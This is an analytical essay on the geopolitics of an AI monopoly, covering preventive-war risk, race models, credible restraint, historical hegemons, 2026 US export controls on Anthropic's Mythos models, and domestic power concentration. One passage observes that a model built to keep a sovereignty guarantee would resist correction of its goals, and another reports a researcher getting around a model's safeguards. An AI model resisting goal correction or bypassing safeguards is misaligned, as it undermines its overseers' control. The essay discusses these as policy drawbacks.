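Researchers disagree widely about how likely rival states would be to fight a monopoly, and nobody has given a convincing estimate. Patell and Guest place Hendrycks and his co-authors at the high end and Zachary Burdette and colleagues at RAND, who published a 2025 article titled *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't*, at the low end.

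*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Burdette and Demelash, sets out the variables that make a preventive attack more or less likely. According to the newsletter Import AI, a later version of the paper implies that the race makes war more likely if leaders believe in powerful AI. Explaining the technology to politicians, which most researchers would consider desirable, could therefore increase the danger.

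Katzke and Futerman reach a much more alarming conclusion from different assumptions. They accept, for the sake of argument, the case for racing to superintelligence, which assumes that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this and care above all about survival. A rival would then see an American project as a threat to its existence. It might judge that a limited attack, with cyberweapons, conventional missiles or even small nuclear weapons, was less dangerous than waiting, because the United States would also want to avoid a full nuclear war.

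On these assumptions, they write, the United States could avoid a serious risk of war in only three ways:

- Its rivals might not have noticed how important superintelligence was. But then there would be nobody to race against.
- It might keep the project secret. But a rival could watch its energy use, construction, supply chains and researchers.
- Its rivals might think they had a good chance of winning. But then the race would be so close that nobody could afford to spend time on safety.

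If China can steal American research, the United States gains no lasting lead, but if it can't, it has more reason to attack. Katzke and Futerman also cite a war game about a race to superintelligence in which the runners-up regularly resorted to direct military conflict. The result is suggestive, but players who know that nobody will die may be more willing to fight than real governments.

Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, take a middle position. They note that states have fought preventive wars when they feared that a rival would gain a decisive advantage. But superintelligence is still theoretical, and they expect many policymakers to dismiss it as science fiction. The two leading countries also have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either attacking the other over what looks like harmless computer research. This could change if a rival's AI were visibly going through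 an intelligence explosion. The United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, and a government might take that risk again to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage.

They also worry about Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. An AI race would make a crisis there more likely to turn into a war. That seems a more plausible route to war than a sudden missile strike on a data centre in Virginia, because China and the United States already have plans and forces for a fight over Taiwan, and a government could go to war there for several reasons at once.

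The low and high estimates conflict less than they seem to, because Katzke and Futerman describe what would happen if leaders were convinced that a monopoly was coming, while the RAND researchers ask how likely leaders are to be convinced and to think that an attack would work. China's behaviour so far supports the lower estimates. Rendall and colleagues see little public sign that China is racing to superintelligence, as we would expect it to if its government thought the winner would rule the world. But President Trump announced in September 2026 that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and if the Chinese government believed him, it would have to reconsider.

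### What RAND's models assume and find

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) uses game theory to analyse when two countries would race to develop AGI. Each country chooses a normal pace or a faster, riskier one. Exactly one country develops AGI and gets a benefit A, while the other gets a smaller benefit B. If either country rushes, both suffer a loss c from accidents, misuse or conflict. If only one rushes, the other still develops AGI first with probability x, which is less than one half.

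Rushing while the other country holds back pays if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

The left side is the extra benefit a country can expect from rushing alone. If A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.25, the left side is 20. If the shared cost is 10, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by rushing whatever the other does, so both end up with 50, although each would have had 60 if both had gone slowly. If the shared cost is 30, a country will hold back if it expects the other to hold back, but will still rush if it expects the other to rush. Trust and verification can help when the shared cost is 30, but would not be enough when it is 10.

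In another version, the countries choose again every round until AGI arrives. Cooperation is easier if AGI is probably far off and a steady pace brings large benefits in the meantime. As AGI gets closer, the prize for being first matters more relative to the benefits of later rounds. A pause that is easy to agree on when nobody expects AGI soon may therefore collapse as AGI approaches, which is when the pause matters most.

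The model assumes that the two countries are identical and have the same beliefs about the risks and benefits. It also doesn't let the loser attack, so it is better at explaining why countries might race than whether they would fight.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models sabotage and pre-emptive strikes. In its simplest game, the United States and China would both grow fastest if they cooperated, but each does best by sabotaging the other. Adding "wonder weapons", repeated rounds or the chance to strike first makes the conflict worse. Cooperation becomes possible when Root adds dangers that build up and threaten both countries, such as the spread of AI to other groups or a loss of control over it.

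Katzke and Futerman are more hopeful. They think racing is so risky that both countries would prefer to hold back if they could trust each other. In their illustration, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A country should then hold back if it sees even a one-in-nine chance that the other will. But these payoffs make falling behind only slightly worse than a race, which is hard to reconcile with their own assumption that the loser would be at the winner's mercy. If the country left behind got −50 instead of 0, each would need to be about 86% sure that the other would hold back. Cooperation would still be the best outcome for both, but they would need very good inspections to reach it.

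### Could the leader promise restraint?

Patell and Guest ask whether the United States could persuade its rivals that it would leave them alone even if it gained a decisive advantage. They call this strategy "restraint", and they call the attack on a country's survival that rivals fear "trampling". They recommend restraint out of self-interest, because a preventive war would do extreme damage to the United States even if it won.

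A promise costs nothing to make, so rivals would look for evidence that the United States meant it. One kind of evidence is a costly signal, an action that an aggressive state would be less willing to take. Patell and Guest consider four kinds of cost, using a classification by the political scientist Kai Quek:

| Kind of cost | When the state pays | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Only if it breaks its promise | A public pledge to respect other countries' sovereignty | A dominant state may not care about its reputation |
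| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | Mobilising troops, which normally signals willingness to fight | An aggressive state would pay it too |
| Instalment cost | Later, whatever it does | Maintaining a military base abroad | An aggressive state would pay it too |
| Reducible cost | Now, but it gets the money back if it keeps its promise | A deposit with a third party | The deposit may be too small to matter |

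Sunk costs are a weak signal of restraint because an aggressive government would accept larger ones than a restrained one. Suppose the United States would lose 20 units of value in a preventive war, and an aggressive American government would value world domination at 100. A restrained government, which has no wish to dominate anyone, would give up as much as 20 to avoid the war. An aggressive one would give up as much as 120, because avoiding the war also gives it the chance to dominate. It can therefore copy any signal a restrained government is willing to send, so the rival can't tell which kind it faces.

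Tying hands can work in the model, but only if the penalty for breaking the promise is at least as large as the gain from domination. The rival would then not need to know whether the government was aggressive, because even an aggressive government would gain nothing overall by breaking its promise. In practice the penalty would probably be too small. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the country benefited, and foreign governments would have few ways to punish a state that no longer needed them.

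Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. A promise has to hold in a future where the United States is far stronger and richer. Its good behaviour now, while other countries can still resist it, is little evidence of what it would do then. A deposit that looks enormous today might also be trivial once AI had made the US economy many times larger.

The type shift problem is that a restrained government may later become aggressive. A rival could be certain that the current president was restrained and still fear the next one. The same president might also become more aggressive as domination came within reach. Suppose the rival would lose 100 if it were dominated and 20 if it fought a preventive war. Even after a signal that fully convinced it the current government was restrained, it would attack if it saw more than a 20% chance of the government turning aggressive. Keeping the perceived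 chance below 20% would be hard because the United States holds a presidential election every four years.

Some of the proposed measures would use American institutions to make a change of policy slower and more visible. The government could appoint officials with a record of restraint, or require the president to consult Congress before a first strike. Congress would have to write such a law carefully. An earlier bill covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, and an attack by AI systems might meet neither condition. Congress could also close the exceptions that let presidents delay reporting covert operations, and demand more information about secret weapons programmes. But new rules for secret AI weapons might convince rivals that such weapons were about to arrive, and so provoke the attack the rules were meant to prevent.

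### Taking away the option of attack

More ambitiously, the United States could make itself unable to dominate other countries, which Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee. It might build AI systems that lack the necessary abilities, such as designing new superweapons, or systems that have them but refuse to use them against other countries. Developers could add respect for sovereignty to the documents they already write describing how a model should behave.

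Nobody yet knows how to make a model refuse reliably, and people with access to its weights can cheaply remove its training to refuse. A rival would also have to check that the United States was not hiding other models, which might require tracking computers all over the country. Even an honest and harmless AI scientist could invent something that the armed forces turned into a weapon.

AI systems will also help build their successors, so each generation would have to refuse to create a successor without the guarantee. Such a system would resist changes to some of its own goals, but safety researchers generally want people to be able to correct an AI that has the wrong goals. Someone could also use the same method to make bad principles permanent.

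Patell and Guest's other ideas depend on technology or political will that does not exist:

- **Escrow:** the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it did not control and use them remotely. If it attacked anyone, that country could seize or destroy them. An aggressive United States might try to capture the chips first, but it would then have to attack two places at once.
- **Active shields:** weapons could have built-in limits that made them useless for a first strike. A weapon that must recognise whether its owner is under attack would be easy to fool. It would be simpler to build one that switched itself off when it entered another country's airspace. Either kind would help only if such weapons made up most of the American arsenal.
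- **Automatic degradation:** a first strike could trigger the shutdown of important American assets, such as the power supply of military data centres. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran had a loosely similar rule, under which UN sanctions returned unless the Security Council voted to stop them. But an enemy might fake the evidence of an attack and shut the assets down.

It is very hard to imagine an American president accepting any of these, and Patell and Guest doubt that one should at present. Their argument is stronger when applied to more modest measures. Rivals are not certain that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will get one, or that it would use it against them. They may also expect to catch up later. Modest measures would only have to keep their fear below the level at which they would risk a war. In the example at the start of this section, that means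 keeping the perceived chance of a monopoly below 62%.

Rivals might reasonably ask for more than restraint. Aarne and Petrie distinguish a guarantee of sovereignty, under which the leader may pull ahead but not threaten anyone's survival, from a guarantee of the balance of power, which keeps the leader from pulling far ahead. The leader would much prefer to guarantee only sovereignty, but a country that was falling behind might prefer a guarantee of the balance of power and would have a reason to insist on it early. If it accepted a guarantee of sovereignty and somebody later invented a weapon that the agreement didn't cover, it would have to renegotiate from a far weaker position.

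A country could also prepare for its rival's success. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) advises the United States, whether or not it is ahead, to make its AI industry more resilient and to develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons. This would ease the commitment problem, because a country that can survive another's breakthrough has less to lose by waiting.

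### Would others combine against an established monopolist?

If nobody prevented the monopoly, other states could still try to ally against it. International relations theorists call this balancing, and many expected states to balance against the United States after the Soviet Union collapsed.

Christopher Layne predicted in *The Unipolar Illusion* (1993) that new great powers would rise and end American dominance between 2000 and 2010. He argued that a state with unbalanced power frightens others whatever its intentions, and that new powers had risen in the same way to challenge France under Louis XIV and Britain in the late nineteenth century. William Wohlforth disagreed in *The Stability of a Unipolar World* (1999). He thought the American lead was too large for a challenge to look worthwhile, and that it covered military, economic and technological power all at once, which no earlier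 leading state had managed. Geography also helped, because the United States was an ocean away, while Russia, China, Japan and Germany were close to one another, so any of them that armed itself against Washington would alarm its neighbours first.

For the first two decades, events mostly supported Wohlforth. No military alliance formed against the United States, and many Eastern European countries joined NATO. Layne acknowledged in *The Unipolar Illusion Revisited* (2006) that traditional balancing had not happened, but he pointed to milder forms, such as "leash-slipping", in which states that do not fear an American attack build up their forces to act more independently.

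China did eventually become a serious challenger, mainly through economic growth. Its economy was about 6% the size of the American one in 1991 and over 60% by the early 2020s, at market exchange rates. Layne was wrong about the date and about how other states would react in the meantime, but he was right that the American lead would shrink.

An AI monopolist would probably face less effective opposition than the United States did. Countries can combine their armies, but an alliance of ten countries without superintelligence would not match one country that has it. The monopolist could also offer access to its technology, and a small country might gain more by accepting than by joining a weak alliance. If the monopolist wanted to prevent a rival from rising as China did, it could exclude potential challengers from the growth its technology produces.

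Other states would have much stronger reasons to oppose a monopoly than they had to oppose American dominance after 1991. Russia and China could tolerate that dominance partly because their nuclear weapons protected them from conquest. A monopolist that could neutralise those weapons would remove that protection, so rival states would have the most reason to join forces while the monopoly was still incomplete and their weapons still worked.

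American allies would also have more influence at that stage than later. An American lead in AI depends on Dutch chipmaking machines and Taiwanese factories, so a few allied governments could slow it down without using force. They would need to act before AI helped the United States manage without them.

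## How would a state without rivals treat other countries?

A state without rivals would probably treat other countries better the more it still needed from them. Britain in the nineteenth century and the United States after 1991 both provided services that much of the world used, and both fought wars against weaker states. But neither could run the world alone, so both had reasons to keep other countries willing to cooperate. A monopoly on advanced AI would give a state more precise ways to reward and punish foreigners, and might eventually let it manage without their help.

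### What theorists expect

The economist Charles Kindleberger argued in *The World in Depression* (1973) that the slump of the 1930s was so long and deep because no country stabilised the world economy. Some country had to keep buying other countries' goods, lend to them and rescue banks in a panic, but Britain no longer could and the United States chose not to. Political scientists developed his argument into hegemonic stability theory, according to which a dominant state provides these services because it gains the most from an orderly world.

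Suppose patrols against pirates cost 30 a year and save the world's traders 100. A country with 40% of world trade saves 40, so it gains even if it pays for all the patrols itself. If ten countries each have 10% of trade, each saves only 10, so none will pay the whole bill, and each has a reason to leave it to the others.

The political scientist Robert Gilpin, in *War and Change in World Politics* (1981), put more weight on what the dominant state gets in return for providing security. It collects revenue and writes the rules to suit itself. A country strong enough to patrol the seas could charge everyone else's ships a toll well above the cost of the patrols.

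Kenneth Waltz argued in *Structural Realism after the Cold War* (2000) that unbalanced power is a danger whoever holds it, because even a dominant state that sincerely wants peace and justice will define them to its own liking. He added that such a state's policy becomes capricious when it has no serious threat to concentrate on. His example is Bosnia, where the United States failed to respond to a genocidal war until Senator Robert Dole moved to make it an issue in the coming presidential election.

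John Ikenberry, another political scientist, thinks a far-sighted winner will restrain itself. After a major war, the strongest state can dominate the others, withdraw, or build an order that they accept. To build such an order, it joins institutions that limit its own freedom and give weaker states a say. Those states then comply willingly, which takes much less effort than forcing them, and the rules may still protect the winner after its lead has shrunk. Ikenberry used this argument in *Institutions, Strategic Restraint, and the Persistence of American Postwar Order* to explain why American alliances outlived the Soviet threat. Waltz replied that strong states keep institutions only while they are useful. When the postwar monetary system stopped serving American interests in 1971, President Nixon abandoned its central rule, that foreign governments could exchange dollars for gold.

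Nuno Monteiro expects frequent wars between the dominant state and weak ones. When there were two superpowers, a small state that felt threatened by one could look to the other for protection. With only one, it has nobody to turn to. Monteiro quotes Iraq's foreign minister, who complained after the war over Kuwait, "We don't have a patron anymore." Most small states give in, but a few resist, often because the dominant state has allied itself with a neighbour they have fought before. Those that resist try to arm themselves, preferably with nuclear weapons, and the dominant state wants to stop them while it still can. They may prefer a war they will probably lose to a concession that leaves them defenceless. Others misjudge what the dominant state will tolerate, as Saddam Hussein did when Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990.

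Monteiro expects such wars even if the dominant state only wants to keep things as they are. If it withdrew from the world instead, other countries would be more likely to fight one another.

### Britain at sea

Britain dominated the oceans for most of the nineteenth century, but it never led other powers by as much as the United States did in 1991. Krauthammer points out in *The Unipolar Moment Revisited* that Britain's army was smaller than those of the European land powers, and that the next two navies together could match its navy.

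Britain provided some of the services that Kindleberger had in mind. The Royal Navy fought piracy, charted coastlines and sold the charts to anyone. Between 1808 and the 1860s it seized about 1,600 slave ships and freed about 150,000 people. Britain opened its market to foreign grain in 1846 and its trade to foreign ships in 1849.

The same navy defeated China in the First Opium War, which began after Chinese officials destroyed British merchants' opium. In 1842 China had to give up Hong Kong, open five ports to trade and pay a large indemnity. Britain also used force in its campaign against the slave trade, sending warships into Brazilian harbours in 1850 to seize slave ships. It was more careful with countries its ships couldn't hurt. When Prussia and Austria attacked Denmark in 1864, Britain had no army able to stop them and stayed out.

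Britain did sometimes agree to limit its own power. In the Declaration of Paris of 1856, it gave up the right to seize most enemy goods carried on neutral ships, a right worth most to the strongest navy. During the First World War, it expanded the list of exceptions until little of this protection remained. Britain kept the promise while it gained from neutral trade and goodwill, but largely abandoned it when it thought it might lose a major war.

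### The United States after 1991

During the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve lent dollars to 14 foreign central banks, the kind of lending Kindleberger thought had been missing in the 1930s. The loans also protected American banks and markets, as hegemonic stability theory would predict.

The World Trade Organization is a good test of Ikenberry's argument. The United States helped create it in 1995 and accepted that its judges could rule against American policy. In 2003 President George W. Bush withdrew tariffs on steel after the United States lost a case and the European Union was ready to retaliate against American exports. The Trump administration later blocked the appointment of new appeal judges, and by December 2019 too few remained to hear appeals. So the institution restrained the strongest state for a time, partly because that state's trading partners could punish it for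 breaking the rules.

The United States had less to fear when it invaded Iraq in 2003 without the Security Council's authorisation. France and Germany objected but could not seriously penalise it.

Monteiro counted the years each great power spent at war. In this table, two great powers over ten years make 20 "great-power years". The last column, which is not Monteiro's, divides the number of wars by calendar years instead.

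| Period | Great-power years | Share at war | Wars involving a great power | Wars per calendar year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1816–1945, several great powers | 791 | 18% | 33 | 0.25 |
| 1946–1989, two | 88 | 16% | 3 | 0.07 |
| 1990–2011, one | 22 | 59% | 4 | 0.18 |

Much of the contrast between the 59% figure and the first period comes from the method. There were about six great powers at a time before 1945, so a year in which one fought and five did not counts as only one-sixth at war. Counted by calendar year, new wars involving a great power were more common before 1945 than after 1990. The Cold War ranked lowest on both measures.

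Wohlforth (2012) objected that Monteiro's measure was a "very convoluted way" of saying Iraq and Afghanistan. Those two wars account for 11 of the 13 years, and both soon became campaigns against insurgents, which a theory about rivalry between states does not obviously explain. Wohlforth considered the period after 1990 the most peaceful since the modern system of states began by other measures, including the number of wars and a person's chance of dying in one. The worst years of the wars in Syria, Ethiopia and Ukraine came after 2012, although by then China was eroding American dominance.

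Monteiro and Wohlforth can both be right, since Monteiro measured how often the dominant state fought and Wohlforth measured how much fighting there was in total. Monteiro's measure matters more to a weak country that has quarrelled with the dominant state. But 22 years of one country's history is too little to separate the effects of unipolarity from those of the September 11 attacks or a particular president, and Monteiro agrees that the period is too short for a proper test.

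The evidence has supported the mechanism better than the count. The United States has not attacked North Korea, which built nuclear weapons, but in June 2025 American aircraft bombed nuclear sites in Iran, which had not built any.

### What a technological monopoly adds

A state that supplied the world with AI over the internet would have more options than a navy, which can close a port or leave it open. It could give one country its best model, sell another an older one, monitor what a third used its models for, and cut off a fourth, all without sending anyone abroad.

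The satellite navigation system GPS is a partial precedent. The United States lets everyone use it for free, but until May 2000 it deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate than the military one, and it can still deny the civilian signal in a particular region. Even though GPS was free, China and the European Union each spent billions on their own systems to protect themselves against American decisions.

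A monopolist could also charge much more. Suppose the best AI is worth 100 a year to a country. If a competitor charges 10 for a slightly older model worth 80, the country can gain 70 by buying the older model, so it will pay no more than 30 for the best one. If the competitor disappears, the price can rise to just under 100. The country still has excellent AI but keeps almost none of the benefit. Free Chinese models now limit what American companies can charge in the same way.

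The holder might prefer to ask for military bases, the repeal of a regulation or a promise not to develop AI instead of money. China refines about 90% of the world's rare-earth metals, and in 2025 it used export licences for them to bargain over American tariffs and technology restrictions rather than simply raising the price.

A state without rivals would also have selfish reasons to share. A country with good, cheap access to AI has less reason to build its own, and better-defended computers abroad make everyone's networks safer. Sharing could also be very cheap. If the American economy grew from $30 trillion to $300 trillion, 1% of it would be $3 trillion a year, about 15 times what rich countries now give in official aid. But being able to afford aid has not been enough to make rich countries generous. They have had a target of giving 0.7% of national income since 1970, and on average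 they have given about half of that or less. *What Trump's Anthropic AI ban means for Britain* (Key, 2026) draws a similar lesson from the hoarding of vaccines during the pandemic.

At first the monopolist would need a lot from other countries. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment told 80,000 Hours that even if AI designs a cure for cancer, somebody has to test it and build the plants to make it. Leicht thinks European countries, Japan and South Korea are good at occupying such bottlenecks. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) argues that AGI would not automatically turn into power, because a state would have to find tasks that AGI could do more cheaply than the alternatives.

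This protects the Netherlands, which makes chipmaking machines, much better than countries that mainly export clothes or call-centre work. Those countries could lose their bargaining power early, because cheap labour is one of the first things AI and robots might replace.

### When compliance no longer has to be bought

Ikenberry's case for restraint is largely that it costs less than force. Suppose a dominant state wants 50 countries to follow its rules. Winning their consent through concessions costs 2 units per country, or 100 in total. Forcing them takes soldiers, spies and officials, and costs 5 per country, or 250 in total, so the state saves 150 by making concessions. If automated surveillance and weapons cut the cost of force to 1 per country, the state would save 50 by using force instead.

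The other reason for restraint was to prepare for decline. A state that expects to be weaker one day benefits from rules that protect the weak, because it may later need that protection itself. A government convinced that its monopoly would last for good would see no point in accepting such rules.

But if AI also made the state enormously rich, the difference in cost between the two policies would hardly matter to it. Saving 50 matters to a state with an income of 1,000 but hardly at all to one with an income of 100,000. The state's treatment of other countries would then depend less on cost and more on what the people running it wanted. They might value other countries' freedom, doubt that the monopoly was permanent, or care about being admired. Those motives are real, but foreigners would have little power to strengthen them.

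War might become rarer under such a state because other countries would be unable to resist it. Monteiro's theory therefore stops applying once one state can control how all the others behave abroad. The period before a state gains that control could be the most violent. If AI made nuclear deterrents unreliable, countries such as Pakistan and North Korea would become about as exposed to attack as Iraq was in 2003. A foreign AI project could also provoke the kind of attack that foreign nuclear programmes provoke now.

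### The restrictions of June 2026

In 2026 other countries got some experience of depending on American permission. In April Anthropic decided that its model Claude Mythos Preview was too good at finding and exploiting software flaws for general release. It gave access to around 50 organisations, mostly American, through its Project Glasswing programme so that they could repair their software first.

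Anthropic then offered Mythos to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. According to Mint's *Anthropic offers Mythos to 150 additional groups*, the company looked for organisations where an attack on their software could cause a catastrophe. The Financial Times named countries including Canada, France, India, Japan and South Korea, but none in Africa or Latin America.

The holder shared this useful protection partly because it gained from safer software everywhere, much as hegemonic stability theory would suggest. But the holder was a company, Anthropic, and it chose the recipients. Mint's *India gets access to Claude Mythos* reports that Anthropic thought other companies might release similar models within six to 12 months.

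On 12 June, the US government sent Anthropic an export control order, days after the company had publicly released Fable 5, a more restricted version of its new model Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) reports that the order barred all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States and those employed by Anthropic. The company could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

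The reasons are still disputed. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that an Amazon researcher found a way around Fable's safeguards and that Amazon's chief executive told officials. Anthropic replied that the method exposed only minor flaws, which other public models could also find. Some reports suggested that officials also feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) notes that this account had a single source and that Anthropic says nobody raised the issue with the company.

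The legal basis was new as well. For years the Commerce Department had advised companies that letting foreigners use software over the internet was not an export. In Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026), the law firm Mayer Brown could find no precedent for a licence requirement that covered every foreigner regardless of country. A customer with employees in Canada sued.

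On 26 June the department let a list of trusted American organisations use Mythos 5 again. Four days later it withdrew the controls on both models, and foreign customers got Fable back on 1 July. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on future releases, according to The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. OpenAI had meanwhile limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request. Brussels negotiated for access to Mythos 5, and the EU's cybersecurity agency was testing it by September, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026).

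The episode fits Waltz's description of capricious policy quite well. The letter gave no details of the security concern, allies had no forum to appeal to, and the policy lasted 18 days. The episode is weaker evidence that the United States would exploit its friends. Leicht calls it a "red herring" on that question because American customers lost Fable too. The partial reopening on 26 June is stronger evidence, since it put American organisations first.

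This case is also a limited test, because there was no monopoly. The European Commission could still use an OpenAI cybersecurity model while it waited for Mythos. IBTimes UK's *Howard Lutnick Reverses Export Freeze* reports that investors warned the freeze was giving Chinese companies time to catch up. A government with no competitors could have kept the controls without worrying about this.

Other countries noticed how conditional their position was. *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026), an Axios report reprinted by Ya Libnan, reports that the EU had just joined Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure supplies of chips and minerals, while Washington was restricting the EU's access to the best models. A Commission spokesman said that European laws were "not up for negotiation", which suggests he thought the EU might be pressed to change them.

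### What middle powers can do

Rich, technically capable countries without leading AI companies disagree about how to respond. The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe* quotes Konrad Rieck of TU Berlin, who wants Europe to build and run its own models because others can switch American ones off at any time. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thinks Europe can't compete and should secure access through contracts, investment in data centres and credible threats over trade.

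Leicht also favours trading computing power for access. American companies are short of data centres, so a country could offer to get a large one running within one or two years. In return, its businesses would get the same models at the same time as American businesses. Leicht would make these deals with companies rather than governments, because a government can reopen an agreement over something unrelated. Talks on a technology deal between Britain and the United States ran into trouble when Washington brought food safety standards into the discussion. A company that depended on a British data centre would also have a reason to lobby against restrictions on Britain.

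Such a contract would help most against ordinary commercial discrimination. If the US government thought a model was dangerous, it would probably not change its mind because of a data centre in Norway. For models like Mythos, Leicht thinks allies would also have to meet American security standards, which would cover their companies' ties to China.

The alternative is for the EU, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan and South Korea to build a joint model as good as the best American ones. Leicht roughly estimates that this would take $500 billion over four years and three million of Nvidia's recent chips. The yearly spending would be less than half a percent of their combined annual output. The project would also need American chips and, at least to begin with, American coding agents. Washington could withhold both, or retaliate by cutting military support. The coalition could threaten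 to hold back chipmaking equipment and memory in reply, but every member would have to resist a better offer from Washington.

A cheaper plan would be to stay a few months behind and publish the results for everyone. Leicht doubts this would work. Washington would oppose it because it would undercut American companies and spread dangerous abilities. It also wouldn't help if those few months turned out to be decisive. It would still help in an ordinary market, where even an inferior alternative limits what the leader can charge.

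Leicht expects the joint project will probably never happen, and would try the access deals first. But Leicht thinks a six-month delay would add at least $100 billion to the project's cost, as chips became scarcer and American companies pulled further ahead. Access deals also protect a country less if the United States stops needing foreign data centres, so a country that relies on one should use the time to become hard to replace in some other way.

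## How would a monopoly change power inside the state that holds it?

The atomic monopoly changed little about American democracy. A bomb can't collect taxes, police a city or do a civil servant's work, so Truman needed voters, soldiers and officials as much as any president before him. Advanced AI could do much of what these people do, so a government that had it might no longer need their cooperation. State institutions would probably control an AI monopoly at first, at least in a democracy. But a head of government, or a few people who controlled the systems, could take it from them, and no foreign rival would be strong enough to interfere.

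### Why rulers share power

The economist Mancur Olson compared rulers to bandits in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993). A roving bandit takes everything a village has and moves on. A "stationary bandit", Olson's term for one who robs the same village every year, does better by taking only part of the harvest, so that people still have a reason to plant, and by keeping other bandits away. His example was the Chinese warlord Feng Yuxiang, who taxed his subjects heavily but suppressed other thieves. Most of his subjects apparently preferred him to the roving bandits.

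Olson and Martin McGuire developed the idea into a model in *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule* (1996). In a simple version, a country produces 100 when there is no tax, and less as the tax rate t rises, because people work and invest less:

output = 100(1 − t)

An autocrat whose only income is tax collects 100t(1 − t), where t is the tax rate. Revenue peaks at 25 when the rate is 50%, and any higher rate brings in less.

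Now suppose that a ruling group also earns a fifth of the country's market income. It receives the tax plus a fifth of what remains after tax:

100t(1 − t) + 20(1 − t)²

This group does best with a tax rate of 37.5%. Compared with a 50% rate, it collects about 1.6 less in tax but earns about 2.8 more from its own businesses, which do better in a larger economy.

| Who rules | Tax rate | Output | Rulers' income | Everyone else's income |
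|---|---|---|---|---|
| An autocrat with no market income | 50% | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| A group earning a fifth of market income | 37.5% | 62.5 | 31.25 | 31.25 |
| A group earning half of market income | 0% | 100 | 50 | 50 |

The rulers are equally selfish in all three rows. In McGuire and Olson's full model, rulers also pay for roads, courts and other public goods because these raise output, so even the group in the last row would levy some tax.

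Rulers have also needed people to fight for them. In 1918, after two years of conscription, Britain gave the vote to nearly all men over 21 and to many women over 30. Politicians found it hard to refuse the vote to men they had sent to the trenches.

### An income that does not depend on citizens

Suppose the autocrat in the first row also receives 1,000 a year from a technology that needs none of the citizens' work. A 50% tax rate still raises the most money, but the autocrat now has much more to lose. Suppose also that a reform, such as letting newspapers expose corrupt officials, would bring in 5 more in tax but add a 1% risk of losing office.

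| | Without the reform | With the reform | Does it pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No technology income | 25 | 99% chance of 30, worth 29.7 | Yes |
| Technology income of 1,000 | 1,025 | 99% chance of 1,030, worth 1,019.7 | No |

The numbers are only an illustration. With these ones, the reform stops being worthwhile once the technology brings in more than 470.

The same ruler might still treat citizens well materially. Abolishing all taxes would cost the ruler 25, or about 2% of income, and would be worth it if it lowered the ruler's chance of losing office by three percentage points. Citizens would keep everything they produced, but they could no longer put pressure on the ruler by withholding taxes.

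Oil gives some governments an income of roughly this kind. Georgy Egorov, Sergei Guriev and Konstantin Sonin, in *Why Resource-Poor Dictators Allow Freer Media* (2009), found that the media were less free in autocracies with more oil. They explain that a dictator without oil needs competent officials, and that a free press helps to check on them.

Researchers dispute whether oil generally makes countries less democratic. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those more dependent on oil exports were less democratic, even after allowing for differences in income. Low taxes and generous spending seemed to reduce the demand for representation, and oil money paid for security forces.

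Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected that oil states might have been autocratic even without oil. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), they followed individual countries over long periods, in some cases back to 1800, and found that growing reliance on oil and minerals did not make a country more autocratic. Ross and Jørgen Andersen replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that the effect began only in the 1970s, when governments nationalised foreign oil companies and started to keep most of the profits. This timing fits Olson's reasoning, which concerns money the ruler controls, but it leaves only a few decades of evidence.

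Thad Dunning argued in *Crude Democracy* (2008) that oil can help democracy, because rich people have less reason to fear that voters will tax them. Norway had long been a democracy when it discovered its large oil fields in 1969, and it remained one. So oil seems more likely to keep an autocrat in power than to turn a democracy into an autocracy, and the same could be true of income from AI.

A ruler who relies on oil income still needs workers to produce the oil and soldiers to protect him, though, whereas AI might eventually replace both. The Shah of Iran had an enormous oil income, but in late 1978 the oil workers went on strike and production collapsed. In February 1979 the army declared itself neutral, and the government he had left behind fell.

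### Fewer supporters to satisfy

How widely a leader shares the money depends on how many supporters the leader needs. This is the central idea of selectorate theory, which Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith and two colleagues set out in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). The selectorate is everyone who has some say in choosing the leader. The winning coalition is the part of the selectorate whose support the leader needs. In a democracy the coalition may be almost half of the voters, while in a military regime it may be a few dozen officers.

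Suppose a ruler has 1 million to spend and could use it for public services worth 10 to every citizen. A coalition of 1,000 people would prefer to divide the money, because each would get 1,000. A coalition of a million people would get only 1 each, so they would prefer the services. The ruler gains by switching from services to private rewards when the coalition falls below 100,000 people.

The statistical evidence for the theory is weaker than its reasoning. In *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival* (2008), Kevin Clarke and Randall Stone properly controlled for how democratic each country was and found that many of the book's results no longer held.

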